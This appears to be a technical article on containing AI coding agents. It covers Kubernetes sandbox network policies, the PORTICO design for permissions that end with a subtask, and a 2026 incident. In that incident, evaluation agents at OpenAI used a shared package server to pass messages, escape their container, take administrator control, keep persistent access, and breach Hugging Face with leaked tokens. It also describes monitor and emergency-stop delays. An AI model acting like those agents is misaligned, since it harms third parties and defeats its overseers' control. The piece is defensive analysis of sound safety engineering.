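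For most agents, it is best to let the runtime delete its own user's claims and to set a `shutdownTime` in case it fails. The agent should not have delete permission. The runtime could be compromised too, so it should send logs and results to storage where it can add files but not delete them. RBAC protects only objects in the cluster, not outside databases.

### The boundary and the network policy

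Agent Sandbox manages sandboxes but leaves isolation to other software. The template's `runtimeClassName` setting specifies the isolation method. The value `gvisor` selects gVisor's user-space kernel, while `kata-vm-isolation` in the Azure example gives each pod a small virtual machine. If the template omits the setting, the cluster uses its default, usually an ordinary container.

An administrator can prevent that omission with an admission policy, a rule that the API server applies before it accepts an object. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* provides a policy that rejects any Sandbox that doesn't request gVisor. It also rejects sandboxes that mount a service-account token or a host folder, run as root, or have no processor and memory limits. It checks every container in the pod, because a privileged setup container could otherwise undo the restrictions on the main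 one.

By default, the pool keeps its waiting sandboxes when their template changes, so a user could receive one with the old, weaker boundary after an administrator has fixed the template. Setting the pool's update strategy to `Recreate` replaces the waiting sandboxes, but not those already in use.

The template also contains the network policy. If an administrator writes no rules, Agent Sandbox allows inbound traffic only from the router, and outbound traffic to the public internet but not to internal addresses. This default helps protect the rest of the cluster, but code in the sandbox can still send data to any public address. An empty list of outbound rules blocks all outbound traffic. A Sandbox created without a template gets no policy, so the operator has to add one, as Agent Sandbox's *Composing Sandbox with Network Policies* explains.

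Kubernetes network policies filter traffic by address and port, not by domain name. To allow a single package mirror by name, an operator needs a proxy or a network plugin that can filter by name. Broad port rules can also allow more than their author expects. According to the Azure example, its agents can't reach the Kubernetes API server, but its rules allow connections on port 443 without naming a destination. API servers often use that port, so the rules don't appear to block access to them.

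A more serious problem is that the cluster may not enforce the policy at all. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* states that a policy has no effect without a network plugin that supports it. Kubernetes still accepts and lists the policy, so it looks active even though the sandbox can contact any address the network allows. The boundary in the Azure example fails more safely, because the pod doesn't start if no machine can run the virtual machine.

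The admission policy doesn't catch this, because it checks the Sandbox's settings, not the network. A test request to a blocked address would catch it. The runtime should send one from each new sandbox, because a pod can start before the plugin has applied a new policy. A warm pool probably reduces that risk, since its pods usually wait a while before an agent uses them.

Closing the network partway through a run is less reliable. All sandboxes from a template share one policy, so tightening it for Alice's tests would also affect Bob's package installation. An operator could start with a strict policy and add a temporary one that opens the network only for Alice's pod. But some network plugins may leave existing connections open when the operator removes the temporary policy, so a program that connected during installation could keep sending data during the tests. Pausing and resuming the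 sandbox after removing the policy would end those connections, because the new pod starts without them.

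## PORTICO: permissions that end when a subtask ends

An operator can open the network for an installation and close it before the tests, but something has to detect that the installation is over. In most of the designs described so far, a permission lasts for one command or for the whole run. Many steps take several commands but are only a small part of the run. Changing one part of a program, for example, might take an agent a dozen commands.

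*Lingering Authority*, a June 2026 paper by Igor Santos-Grueiro, addresses the problem of an agent that receives a right for one step and can still use it after that step ends. The leftover right does no harm by itself. But if the agent later reads a file with planted instructions, those instructions can make it use any right that is still open. Ending rights early reduces the damage from a failure that starts later, but not from one that starts while the right is open.

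Few coding agents end permissions this way. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that allows, refuses or asks about each tool call according to its rules and a general mode such as read-only. It does not tie permissions to subtasks. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight production coding agents and found that approvals from earlier tasks and sessions can let later actions run without asking the user again.

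PORTICO, Santos-Grueiro's design, places a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor grants extra rights when a step needs them and withdraws them when the step ends.

### The task contract

In the paper's main example, an agent has to pass an optional timeout setting from `src/api.py` into `src/serialization.py`. It starts with the API file, needs the serialization file for a while, and should lose access to that file once the tests pass. The repository also contains `notes/packaging.md`, which looks relevant but isn't part of the task. A fixed allowlist would have to include the serialization file for the whole run or leave it out.

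Before the run, somebody writes a task contract. PORTICO compiles it into a policy with four parts, *P* = (ℰ₀, Γ, Λ, *G*).

| Part | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rights | ℰ₀ | Read and edit the API file and its test, and run that test |
| Grant rules | Γ | On request, edit the serialization file and read its test |
| Closing rules | Λ | End the grant when the tests pass, the subgoal is complete or the phase ends |
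| Global bans | *G* | Never read the packaging notes, change `requirements.txt` or contact any host |

PORTICO also needs a catalogue that translates each tool call into a description, β, of what the call would do. The description covers the tool, the kind of access, the resource, the effect, the purpose and the current phase of the task. This translation matters most for the shell, because a single command can read one file, change another and contact a server.

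### From request to rejected handle

The agent acts through handles, which are references, such as `g0001:r1`, that PORTICO looks up in its own records. Each handle is valid for one task, one resource, one kind of access and one effect, and only during one epoch, the period when a particular grant is active. In the example, a grant goes through the following stages.

1. PORTICO gives the agent handles for its initial rights.
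2. The agent tries to read the packaging notes. No grant rule covers them, so PORTICO refuses and the agent's rights stay the same.
3. The agent asks for access to the serialization file. PORTICO finds a matching grant rule and checks the request against the current phase and the global bans.
4. PORTICO records a grant and creates handles for the serialization file and its test. They appear among the agent's tools at its next step. The request itself doesn't open either file.
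5. The agent reads and edits the serialization file through its handles, and PORTICO checks each call.
6. The tests pass. Before it considers the agent's next call, PORTICO closes the grant and removes its handles from the agent's tools.
7. The agent tries an old handle again. PORTICO finds that its epoch has closed and refuses the call before anything touches the file.

PORTICO applies the same test at every step. The agent can use a right (β, κ), where κ records where the right came from, only if *G* and the current phase both permit it and κ is either an initial right or a live grant.

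The agent may well remember the path `src/serialization.py` after step 6, but without a live handle the path gives it no access. Capsicum's descriptors work similarly, but the kernel enforces them on everything a process does, while PORTICO checks only the calls that pass through its monitor.

Closing one grant doesn't always end access, because another grant may cover the same file. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that two systems with identical permissions can need to allow different access after the same revocation, depending on who granted what. A monitor that stores only current permissions can't distinguish the two systems. PORTICO avoids this problem by recording the grant behind each right and removing only the rights that depend on the closed grant.

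### Four sets of rights

PORTICO distinguishes four sets of possible actions, each contained in the one before it. At any step *t*:

*A*avail(*t*) ⊇ *A*reach(*t*) ⊇ *A*adm(*t*) ⊇ *V*(*t*)

An action is available if the runtime has a tool for it. It is reachable if the sandbox also lets that tool get to the resource, and admissible if the contract permits it now or could permit it under a grant rule. It is executable, and so belongs to *V*(*t*), only if the agent holds a valid handle for it at that moment. Before the agent requests its grant, typical actions in the example would fall into these sets:

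| Action | Available | Reachable | Admissible | Executable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the API file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the serialization file | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the packaging notes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read a file outside the sandbox | Yes | No | No | No |

A grant changes the last column for the serialization file to "Yes", and closing the grant changes it back. The "Reachable" column stays the same because it depends on the sandbox's file rules, which PORTICO doesn't change. If code in the sandbox can open the serialization file without a tool call, it can still do so after the grant closes.

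### Who decides that a step is over

PORTICO does not rely on the agent to report that it has finished, even though the agent usually knows best. Only three kinds of event can close a grant: a result from a test process that the monitor launched, a change of subgoal or phase reported by the software that organises the work, or a decision by an authenticated person. If the agent writes `subgoal_complete`, PORTICO only logs it as untrusted text.

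The reason is prompt injection. If the agent could extend a grant by reporting that it needed more time, a planted instruction could make it do so and keep the grant open. A false report that it had finished is less dangerous because it only removes a right, but it could still interrupt legitimate work. It could also grant the next phase's rights too early if ending one phase started the next.

The agent can't reopen a closed grant by asking again. A new grant for the same file requires a new trusted event, such as a human approval or the start of another phase. The agent's requests can only select a rule already in the contract.

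The agent can still influence the test results, though, because the monitor launches the tests but the agent writes the code they check. An agent under an attacker's influence could leave a bug in the serialization file so that the tests keep failing and the grant stays open. The grant would still close at the end of the phase, but a time limit would be a useful addition. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two other limits that don't rely on the agent. One caps the number of operations instead of the time, so a fast agent can't do more damage than a slow one before the right expires. The other ends a helper agent's rights soon after its parent agent stops running.

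### What happened in the tests

*Lingering Authority* tests PORTICO on three sets of purpose-built coding tasks and one set based on real repositories. Suite A has 17 scenarios with forbidden files or actions within easy reach. Suite B has 37 programming tasks, many of which need a temporary right, and Suite C has 14 legitimate tasks surrounded by hostile or misleading material. The main model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, attempted each task five times under each condition.

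One baseline gave the agent full access, another used a fixed allowlist that was the same for every task, and the third used a coarse sandbox that confined the agent to the workspace and restricted sensitive paths, processes and network access. PORTICO ran in two versions, one with only the initial rights and one that could also issue grants. A violation is a forbidden action that the agent actually carried out.

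| Measure | Full access | Fixed allowlist | Coarse sandbox | PORTICO, initial rights only | PORTICO with grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A, violation rate | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Suite B, success rate | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Suite C, success rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Suite C, violation rate | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

PORTICO's zero violation rates are almost guaranteed, because the monitor and the scorer use the same contract to decide what to block and what to count as a violation. A violation could occur only if PORTICO failed to enforce its own rules. The paper acknowledges this and says the rates measure enforcement, not whether a system can work out the right policy. The baselines' rates are more informative, although the scenarios were designed to encourage violations. They show that a sandbox can work as intended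 and still give an agent access to much that the task doesn't need.

The success rates in Suite B are the better evidence for grants, because no contract can guarantee that an agent finishes its work. With only its initial rights, the agent completed about a fifth of its runs. With grants, it completed 161 of 185, compared with 180 under the fixed allowlist. The paper attributes PORTICO's failures to grants that were too narrow, missing options for requesting access, overcautious blocking and the model's instability. Each grant also uses a step, because the handles appear only at the next step, and the agent had only six steps in the main Suite B runs.

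To isolate the effect of ending a grant, which these figures don't do, the paper compares PORTICO with a version that never revokes grants. Both gave the agent the same initial rights and the same grants at the same moments, and both completed all 10 runs without leaving the contract's scope. The agent then tried to read a file again after the grant for that file should have ended. PORTICO allowed none of the 10 attempts, and the non-revoking version allowed all 10.

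Other tests tried more harmful actions. In six scripted cases, the agent used a temporary right once and then tried to write to a file through the old handle. PORTICO stopped all six attempts, and the non-revoking version stopped none. The results were the same in six more scripted cases and in six with a live model. Each of these two sets had two file writes, two Git changes and two network requests to dummy hosts. For the live cases, the researcher set up the handle in advance and gave the model a planted instruction to reuse it after the grant had closed.

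These results show that revocation works in the implementation, but not how often it would prevent harm. A version that never closes a grant will naturally accept an old handle. The paper describes the scripted write test as a check that the system follows its protocol, and says the later cases don't estimate how often attacks succeed. It treats repeated runs as checks on reproducibility, not as independent samples.

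The paper scores these reuse tests with separate files that the monitor never reads, so that enforcement and scoring don't rely on the same contract. This catches a monitor that reports a refusal but still lets the action happen. It doesn't independently check which rights should have ended, because the same project decided that for both the monitor and the scoring files.

### Does hiding a right help?

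When a grant closes, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's list of tools and refuses it if the agent still tries to use it. The paper suggests that removal is useful because a model may keep planning around an option it can see. It tests this with another version that showed the agent a broad range of possible actions but applied the same checks when the agent tried one.

Neither version carried out a forbidden action. On four tasks that continued after a grant had closed, each run five times, the agent made 67 blocked attempts with PORTICO and 84 with the broad list. On a second set of eight tasks, it made more blocked attempts with PORTICO (48) than with the broad list (39). The paper therefore doesn't claim that hiding rights generally improves the agent's behaviour.

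In both versions, the safety result comes from refusing an action when the agent attempts it, so a team with limited time should build that check first. Removing expired tools from the list may also save the agent wasted steps, but the evidence is mixed.

### The cost of closing too early

The real-repository suite covers 14 contracts for Python projects such as Flask and Requests. In the main runs, all six conditions, including full access, completed every contract without a violation. PORTICO's grants can therefore work with the layout of real projects, but these runs don't show a safety benefit because there were no violations to prevent.

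In further runs with other models and settings, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model setup, while the non-revoking version completed all 42. PORTICO stayed within scope each time, but some contracts closed a grant while the agent still had legitimate work to do, and some gave it no trusted way to regain the permission. In other cases, the model didn't request a new grant.

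A loss of 11 in 42 would lead many developers to turn revocation off. The paper argues that people can see an unfinished task but may not notice a leftover right until somebody misuses it. Revoking a right to publish software or delete data is worth some unfinished tasks. Revoking the right to read an ordinary source file probably isn't, because the agent has already seen the file and closing the grant doesn't erase the contents from the conversation. Developers could reasonably begin by revoking rights to write, delete and use the network, and leave harmless read access open.

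GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 were also tested on three of the paper's grant tasks. With full access, GPT-5.5 left the permitted scope in two of the three tasks, while the other models stayed within it. None of the models committed a violation with PORTICO or with the version that does not revoke permissions. Three tasks are too few to show whether better models need less supervision.

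### Contracts and calls the monitor can't see

PORTICO enforces its contract even when the contract is wrong. The paper tested this by altering the contract for the timeout task. Without the rule for the serialization file, the agent couldn't finish. When the initial rights included that file, the agent had access from the start, so there was nothing to grant or revoke. When the contract wrongly listed the packaging notes as a permitted extension, PORTICO let the agent read them.

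Writing a contract for every task would be slow, but eight templates cover the paper's 70 test tasks. On held-out tasks, the templates reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures. But those tasks came from the same collection, so a company's own projects may need many more templates. The paper did not measure how long contracts take to write or review, or whether two people would write the same contract for a task.

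PORTICO's guarantees also depend on every action passing through the monitor and on the catalogue describing each action correctly. The monitor bans some shell commands and refuses any it can't classify unless a person approves them. But a command it can classify may start a program that does something else. In the timeout example, the agent can edit and run `tests/test_api.py`, so it could write a test that changes the serialization file even after the grant has closed. The monitor would detect only the permitted test command.

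Wang and Zheng's objection to lists of permitted programs therefore applies here too. According to the PORTICO paper, the system complements a sandbox and covers only mediated calls. To close this gap, the sandbox would have to make the serialization file read-only for the test process when the grant ends. It couldn't also block reading, because the tests have to load the file to run. PORTICO can stop the agent's own tools from reading the file, but a test can still print its contents.

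### Actions already under way

A right can end while the agent is using it. This could not happen in PORTICO's test system, which handled one request at a time. According to the paper, a runtime that handles several requests at once must either process the closing event before the action takes effect or check the handle again immediately before it does. Otherwise, revoking a right stops only new requests.

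Many runtimes don't handle this well. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Agents SDK. In every one, a tool could still change something after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a related problem in which an approval prompt stays on screen after the user stops the agent, and clicking "Allow" can still run the step. Runtimes could prevent this by withdrawing open prompts and checking for a stop before every tool starts, though neither measure helps with a tool that is already running.

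In a follow-up paper, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that the service that makes a change should also do the final permission check. It should do both as one indivisible operation, so that the permission can't be revoked in between.

One experiment had agents fix a bug, test the fix and publish it. After the agent had read its approval to publish, the owner withdrew the approval without telling the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each did this task four times. When the release service checked only that the code it was replacing hadn't changed, all 12 releases went through without a valid approval. When it also checked the approval as part of the update, none did. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent then published to a separately approved staging area, which its instructions named as the alternative, so a last-moment refusal need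 not waste the agent's work.

Telling the agent that its approval has ended also helps. In 36 other runs where approval or another required condition changed midway, Sonnet 5.5 completed an unauthorised change in 30 when it received no notice and in none when it did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, notice reduced the number of runs with an unauthorised change from 25 to one. A runtime should give such notices, but it can't rely on them, because conditions may change after the agent has sent its request.

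The indivisible check is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a single-use reservation that expires, which the other service uses up as it makes the change. If the owner withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation still works until it expires, so some limited lingering authority remains. A shorter expiry reduces this risk but causes more legitimate requests to fail. In a test with 16 simultaneous requests for different resources on one virtual machine, 95.5 percent finished within a 100-millisecond limit, and all finished within one second.

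On an ordinary Unix system, a program that has opened a file for writing can usually keep writing after the file's permissions change. To end its write access completely, the sandbox's backend must stop the program or give it access to the file through a restricted route that the backend can cut off.

### Applying the same life cycle to network access

PORTICO's network tests used dummy hosts, but the same permission life cycle could control network access for a real installation. Suppose an agent needs to reach `registry.npmjs.org` to install a project's packages but must not have network access while it runs the project's tests. The contract would start with no outbound network access and include a grant rule for that host. The grant would end when the installation command exits or after five minutes, whichever comes first.

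1. The agent asks for access to the registry, and the monitor finds the matching rule.
2. The adapter tells the backend to allow the host. Once the backend confirms the change, the monitor gives the agent a handle for running `npm ci`.
3. The agent runs the installation.
4. The runtime sees the command exit, or the five minutes run out. The monitor closes the handle, and the adapter tells the backend to block the host again and cut any open connections.
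5. The runtime sends a request to the registry from inside the sandbox. If the request fails as it should, the tests can start.

The backend has to enforce the network rule in steps 2 and 4. The monitor can block another `npm ci`, but an installation script may have left a program running in the background. That program can send data without making a tool call, so closing the handle doesn't stop it. Khan reaches a similar conclusion about a separate gate for agents' actions, and uses routes enforced by the kernel to keep network traffic from bypassing it.

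If the backend can't confirm that it has blocked the host, or the request in step 5 succeeds, the runtime should stop the sandbox.

Blocking the host also takes time. In tests of *Airlock*, a system for containing faults that spread between agents, a control command to the busiest site took up to 2.3 seconds at the 99th percentile. A program that uploads 10 megabytes a second could send 23 megabytes in that time, far more than it needs to leak a password. The runtime should therefore wait for the backend to confirm the block before allowing secrets into the sandbox.

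Network access and credentials need separate controls. *Airlock* can separately hold back a task's outgoing traffic, revoke a grant or revoke a credential. In a running smart-home service, it could withdraw an assistant's right to control a lamp while letting it keep answering questions. For the installation, blocking the registry would not cancel a token the agent had used to log in there, so the closing step should revoke it too.

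Backends differ in how well they could support permissions that end with a subtask. Vercel's live rule changes would suit this. A proxy outside the sandbox, like Claude Code's, would also suit it because every connection passes through the proxy. Some Kubernetes network plugins and the Docker settings documented for OpenAI's SDK would not.

If a backend can't change its rules reliably, using two sandboxes is safer. The runtime can install the packages in one with access to the registry, copy the project into another with no network, and delete the first. The copied files may include a malicious package, but it can't send anything out from the new sandbox, and deleting the first sandbox stops any program the package left running there. The extra start-up and copying add little overhead if the agent changes phase only once or twice.

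## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026: separate containers, shared services

Separate sandboxes protect tasks from each other only if a failure in one can't spread to another through something they share. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran agents in separate containers that all fetched software packages from one internal service. The agents used that service to exchange messages and to reach the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

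Most of the details come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the report's key findings, and Hugging Face has published its own timeline. OpenAI and Hugging Face both found that agents had exploited previously unknown software flaws. But some of the most important steps didn't require a flaw, because OpenAI had already given the agents the access they used.

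### The intended design

OpenAI's research environment gave each training or evaluation run its own container. An agent could have a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer, while separate rules that varied by workload controlled the container's network access. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access or no tools, and others could install packages or browse in a limited way.

The containers were not supposed to contact public package registries directly. They used Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted itself. Some workloads could also get internet content through a second service, WebCache, which applied central rules. OpenAI wanted to limit outside connections and be able to trace what each agent did on the network.

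This resembles the read-only mirror that would have suited most of AISI's tests, with two important differences. OpenAI gave many workloads the same Artifactory credential, which agents could use to leave files on the server even though OpenAI's timeline labels it a "reader" credential. Artifactory also had its own internet connection for downloading packages, so a run with no internet access could write to a machine that had it.

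The breach started with ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Such unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on Artifactory, so the agents seem to have looked for outside help mainly when they were stuck.

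### May and June: notes, internet access and a decision not to stop

On May 12, an agent in a training run was missing a file its task required. It left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. The shared credential allowed this, so the agents didn't have to exploit anything. OpenAI could have prevented it by giving runs read-only access, or giving each run a storage area that the others couldn't see.

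On May 26, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet through the server's own connection. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They used the tokens through WebCache to create a repository on Hugging Face, which means WebCache was passing on requests to change outside sites as well as requests to read them. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity contributed to the July breach.

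Around this time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the notes and some cases of forbidden internet access. The training continued.

On June 26, agents running ExploitGym used another flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator access to Artifactory. They created accounts there that would outlast their runs, so deleting a container would no longer have removed all the access its agent had gained. Until July 4, agents could also run commands on the server.

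On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. They may have considered network scanning normal in a test of hacking ability, but by then the agents had moved well outside the test.

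These staff were best placed to prevent the breach because they had connected the activity to a particular evaluation two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was more critical, reporting that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

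### July: shutdown, resumption and detection

Heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4. On July 5, responders found an unauthorised account and signs that somebody had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on July 6. The known vulnerable functions were blocked, and new workloads did not include the shared credential.

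The rebuild also erased the agents' notes, but only as a side effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the notes or their importance. Other staff had seen the notes in late May and again on June 27. The leaders therefore lacked this information when deciding whether to restart the evaluations.

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The repairs had closed the route responders knew about, but agents could still connect to Artifactory, which could still connect to the internet. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, an agent had reached a public website. Later that day, agents found another way to leave messages for one another. OpenAI could have prevented both by keeping the evaluations paused or running them without Artifactory.

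On July 9, an agent broke out of its container, took control of the virtual machine around it and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network rules still blocked the connection, but they didn't cover Artifactory, the route OpenAI had left open for packages, so the agent went through that instead.

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. They belonged to the platform's users and gave read and write access. The agent posted them where agents in other runs could find them, and the breach of Hugging Face's production systems began the next day.

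Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to check whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's connection to the breach became clear on July 20, a day after an alert at OpenAI. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

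### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

The agents ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to one Kubernetes cluster and created a privileged pod in another. They went from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face counted 17,613 actions in its timeline.

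Agents also read private datasets and obtained credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging. One changed a private source repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but the change never reached any released software. The agents mostly copied information, but an agent with full control of a machine can normally also delete what is on it. Under the rule for estimating reach, damage that an agent could do counts even if it never happens.

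Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's timeline, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, most already had the correct answer but believed the scoring code would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

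An agent has the same access even if its motive is harmless. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The agents didn't always distrust goals from other agents, so the package server carried both instructions and information between runs.

The agents also used a sandbox at Modal, a cloud company. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, as saying that a customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandboxes. Modal's isolation held, but the agents didn't need to break it because they could attack other systems from the customer's container.

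### Applying the reach-of-a-failure rule

OpenAI had separated the computing for each run, so a simple count would put one container within reach of a faulty agent. Adding the shared service and the credentials gives a different result:

1. The agent starts with everything it can change in its own container.
2. The shared credential adds the parts of Artifactory that the agent can write to.
3. Artifactory adds every run that reads what the agent leaves there.
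4. Artifactory's internet connection adds outside sites, if an agent can make the server contact them.
5. Credentials found on those sites add the accounts they open.
6. Each account or system may hold further credentials, so the count starts again from there.

The first three steps required no software flaw, so OpenAI could have seen before the evaluation began that one run might influence many others. The fourth step did require a flaw, as did much of what happened at Hugging Face. A count that assumed all software works correctly would therefore have been incomplete. Allowing for a failure in Artifactory would have added the whole internet to the count.

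On July 9, an agent replaced a trusted container image on Artifactory, the shared package cache, with one of its own. Other workloads could then have downloaded and run the agent's image, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

Administrator access also carried over from one run to the next. On July 19, agents based on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting the earlier agents' containers had not prevented this, because the keys were stored outside them.

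The tokens found online were a separate problem. Neither OpenAI nor its sandboxes had issued them, so no sandbox setting listed what they allowed, which was determined by Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face or the users who had exposed the tokens could have revoked them. The sandbox could only control network access to stop an agent from finding or using them.

### Narrower rights at each stage

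The table suggests a narrower permission for each stage. "Adopted later" means OpenAI made or announced the change after that stage. "Inference" means the suggestion is inferred from the account above. The agents repeatedly found new flaws, so whether any of these changes would have been enough is a matter of judgment.

| Stage | Authority present | Narrower right | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12: notes between runs | A shared credential that could write to Artifactory | Read-only access, with a separate credential for each run | Inference |
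| May 26: changes made on Hugging Face through WebCache | A web service that passed on changes as well as reads | Reading only, with no outside credentials in requests | Inference |
| May 26 and July 8: internet access through Artifactory | The server's own internet connection | No access to Artifactory from runs | Adopted later |
| June 26: administrator access | Access to functions that issue credentials | Access only to package downloads | Inference |
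| June 27: the evaluation continues | Permission to keep running during an investigation | Permission that ends unless staff can clear the alert within 30 minutes | Adopted later |
| July 10: Hugging Face tokens | Write access to users' accounts | Short-lived tokens that each cover one repository | Inference |
| July 11–13: spread inside Hugging Face | Credentials that opened further systems | Credentials limited to each worker's own job | Inference |
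| July 19: keys from earlier runs | Stored files that other runs could read | Private storage that the runtime deletes after each run | Inference |

Removing access to Artifactory would probably have helped most, because the agents could have done little with a Hugging Face token if they couldn't contact Hugging Face. A more restricted token would have limited damage to one account, but the agents could still have reached every other site.

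Tighter limits can also make more tasks impossible. The first note appeared because an agent couldn't get a file it needed, and OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more when the expected tools were missing. An evaluator should therefore supply the required files in advance and give the agent an accepted way to report that a task is impossible and stop.

Time limits might have helped too. In the ExploitGym runs, agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more reasoning effort available. Stuck agents work for longer, so the extra time may not have caused all of the increase. But a limit on reasoning would still have ended some runs before the agents started looking for a way out.

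### The delay in deciding and the delay in stopping

An emergency stop is delayed first while somebody decides that the run should end, and then while the system ends it. A faster switch shortens only the second delay.

Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym on the day of the alert, but OpenAI didn't take Artifactory offline until eight days later. The problem on June 27 was that nobody had decided to shut it down, so a switch that worked instantly would have made no difference.

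The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, took control of a machine that ran Artifactory, and created a new administrator account. OpenAI didn't fully block new ExploitGym runs until July 20.

OpenAI's August plan aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes after monitoring detected worrying activity, and to page them at any hour for severe alerts. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded.

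If staff had applied the second 30-minute limit to the July 19 alert, and the runs had stopped promptly, the agents would have lost access more than two hours before the first recorded theft of secrets. But the limit might not have covered that alert, because it came from a general security tool and its importance wasn't immediately clear.

A separate incident on September 20 showed that an early alert isn't enough to stop an agent quickly. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in a training sandbox used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the first question got through, and someone at OpenAI acknowledged it within another three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours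 after the alert.

| Event | Time to recognise or decide | Time until the activity stopped |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 alert | Staff advised against stopping | Artifactory went offline eight days later |
| July 19 alert | Up to 5 hours 34 minutes | Staff began stopping runs after 5 hours 34 minutes |
| September 20 alert | Staff acknowledged it in 3 minutes | About 2.5 hours after the alert |
| Current targets | 30 minutes to rule out a false alert | 35 seconds after the decision |

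The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system for tracking and stopping model workloads in the company's research infrastructure. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the process:

1. A monitoring model examines an agent's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it can raise an alert or pause the job itself.
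2. The monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of a job that should stop.
3. When the job next requests output from the model, the system that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the system refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that briefly stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove it, but this would save little time. If staff take 30 minutes to decide, those 35 seconds make up less than 2 percent of the total delay. Faster and more reliable decisions would save much more.

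Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or somebody shuts it off or tampers with it, jobs that depend on it can't get model output until it works again. By default, Claude Code instead runs commands without a sandbox when the sandbox can't start. An outage could interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but a delayed training run is easier to recover from than a second breach. An agent also has less reason to attack Control Room if disabling it stops the agent too.

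Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. At Hugging Face, agents installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the model would have cut off new commands, but the program would have kept running and the stolen credentials would have stayed valid. On July 20, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. An emergency stop therefore also needs a procedure for revoking credentials and deleting whatever the agents leave behind.

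Stan also reports doubts that an emergency switch can control a large model, because such models may run in data centres that the company doesn't control. Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, and OpenAI says its public services have their own shutdown procedures. Neither would stop a model if somebody copied its weights and ran them elsewhere.

### Training without the live internet

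OpenAI made its first changes on July 20, and they went further than the repairs of July 5. OpenAI required a microVM for every workload in the affected environment and at first blocked all outbound network traffic. It also cut off access to Artifactory and later removed the server.

The August plan added two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, so an agent that defeats the sandbox's rules should still face the cluster's. The plan bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. It also aims to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network rules, so that an attacker who controls the service can't remove its restrictions.

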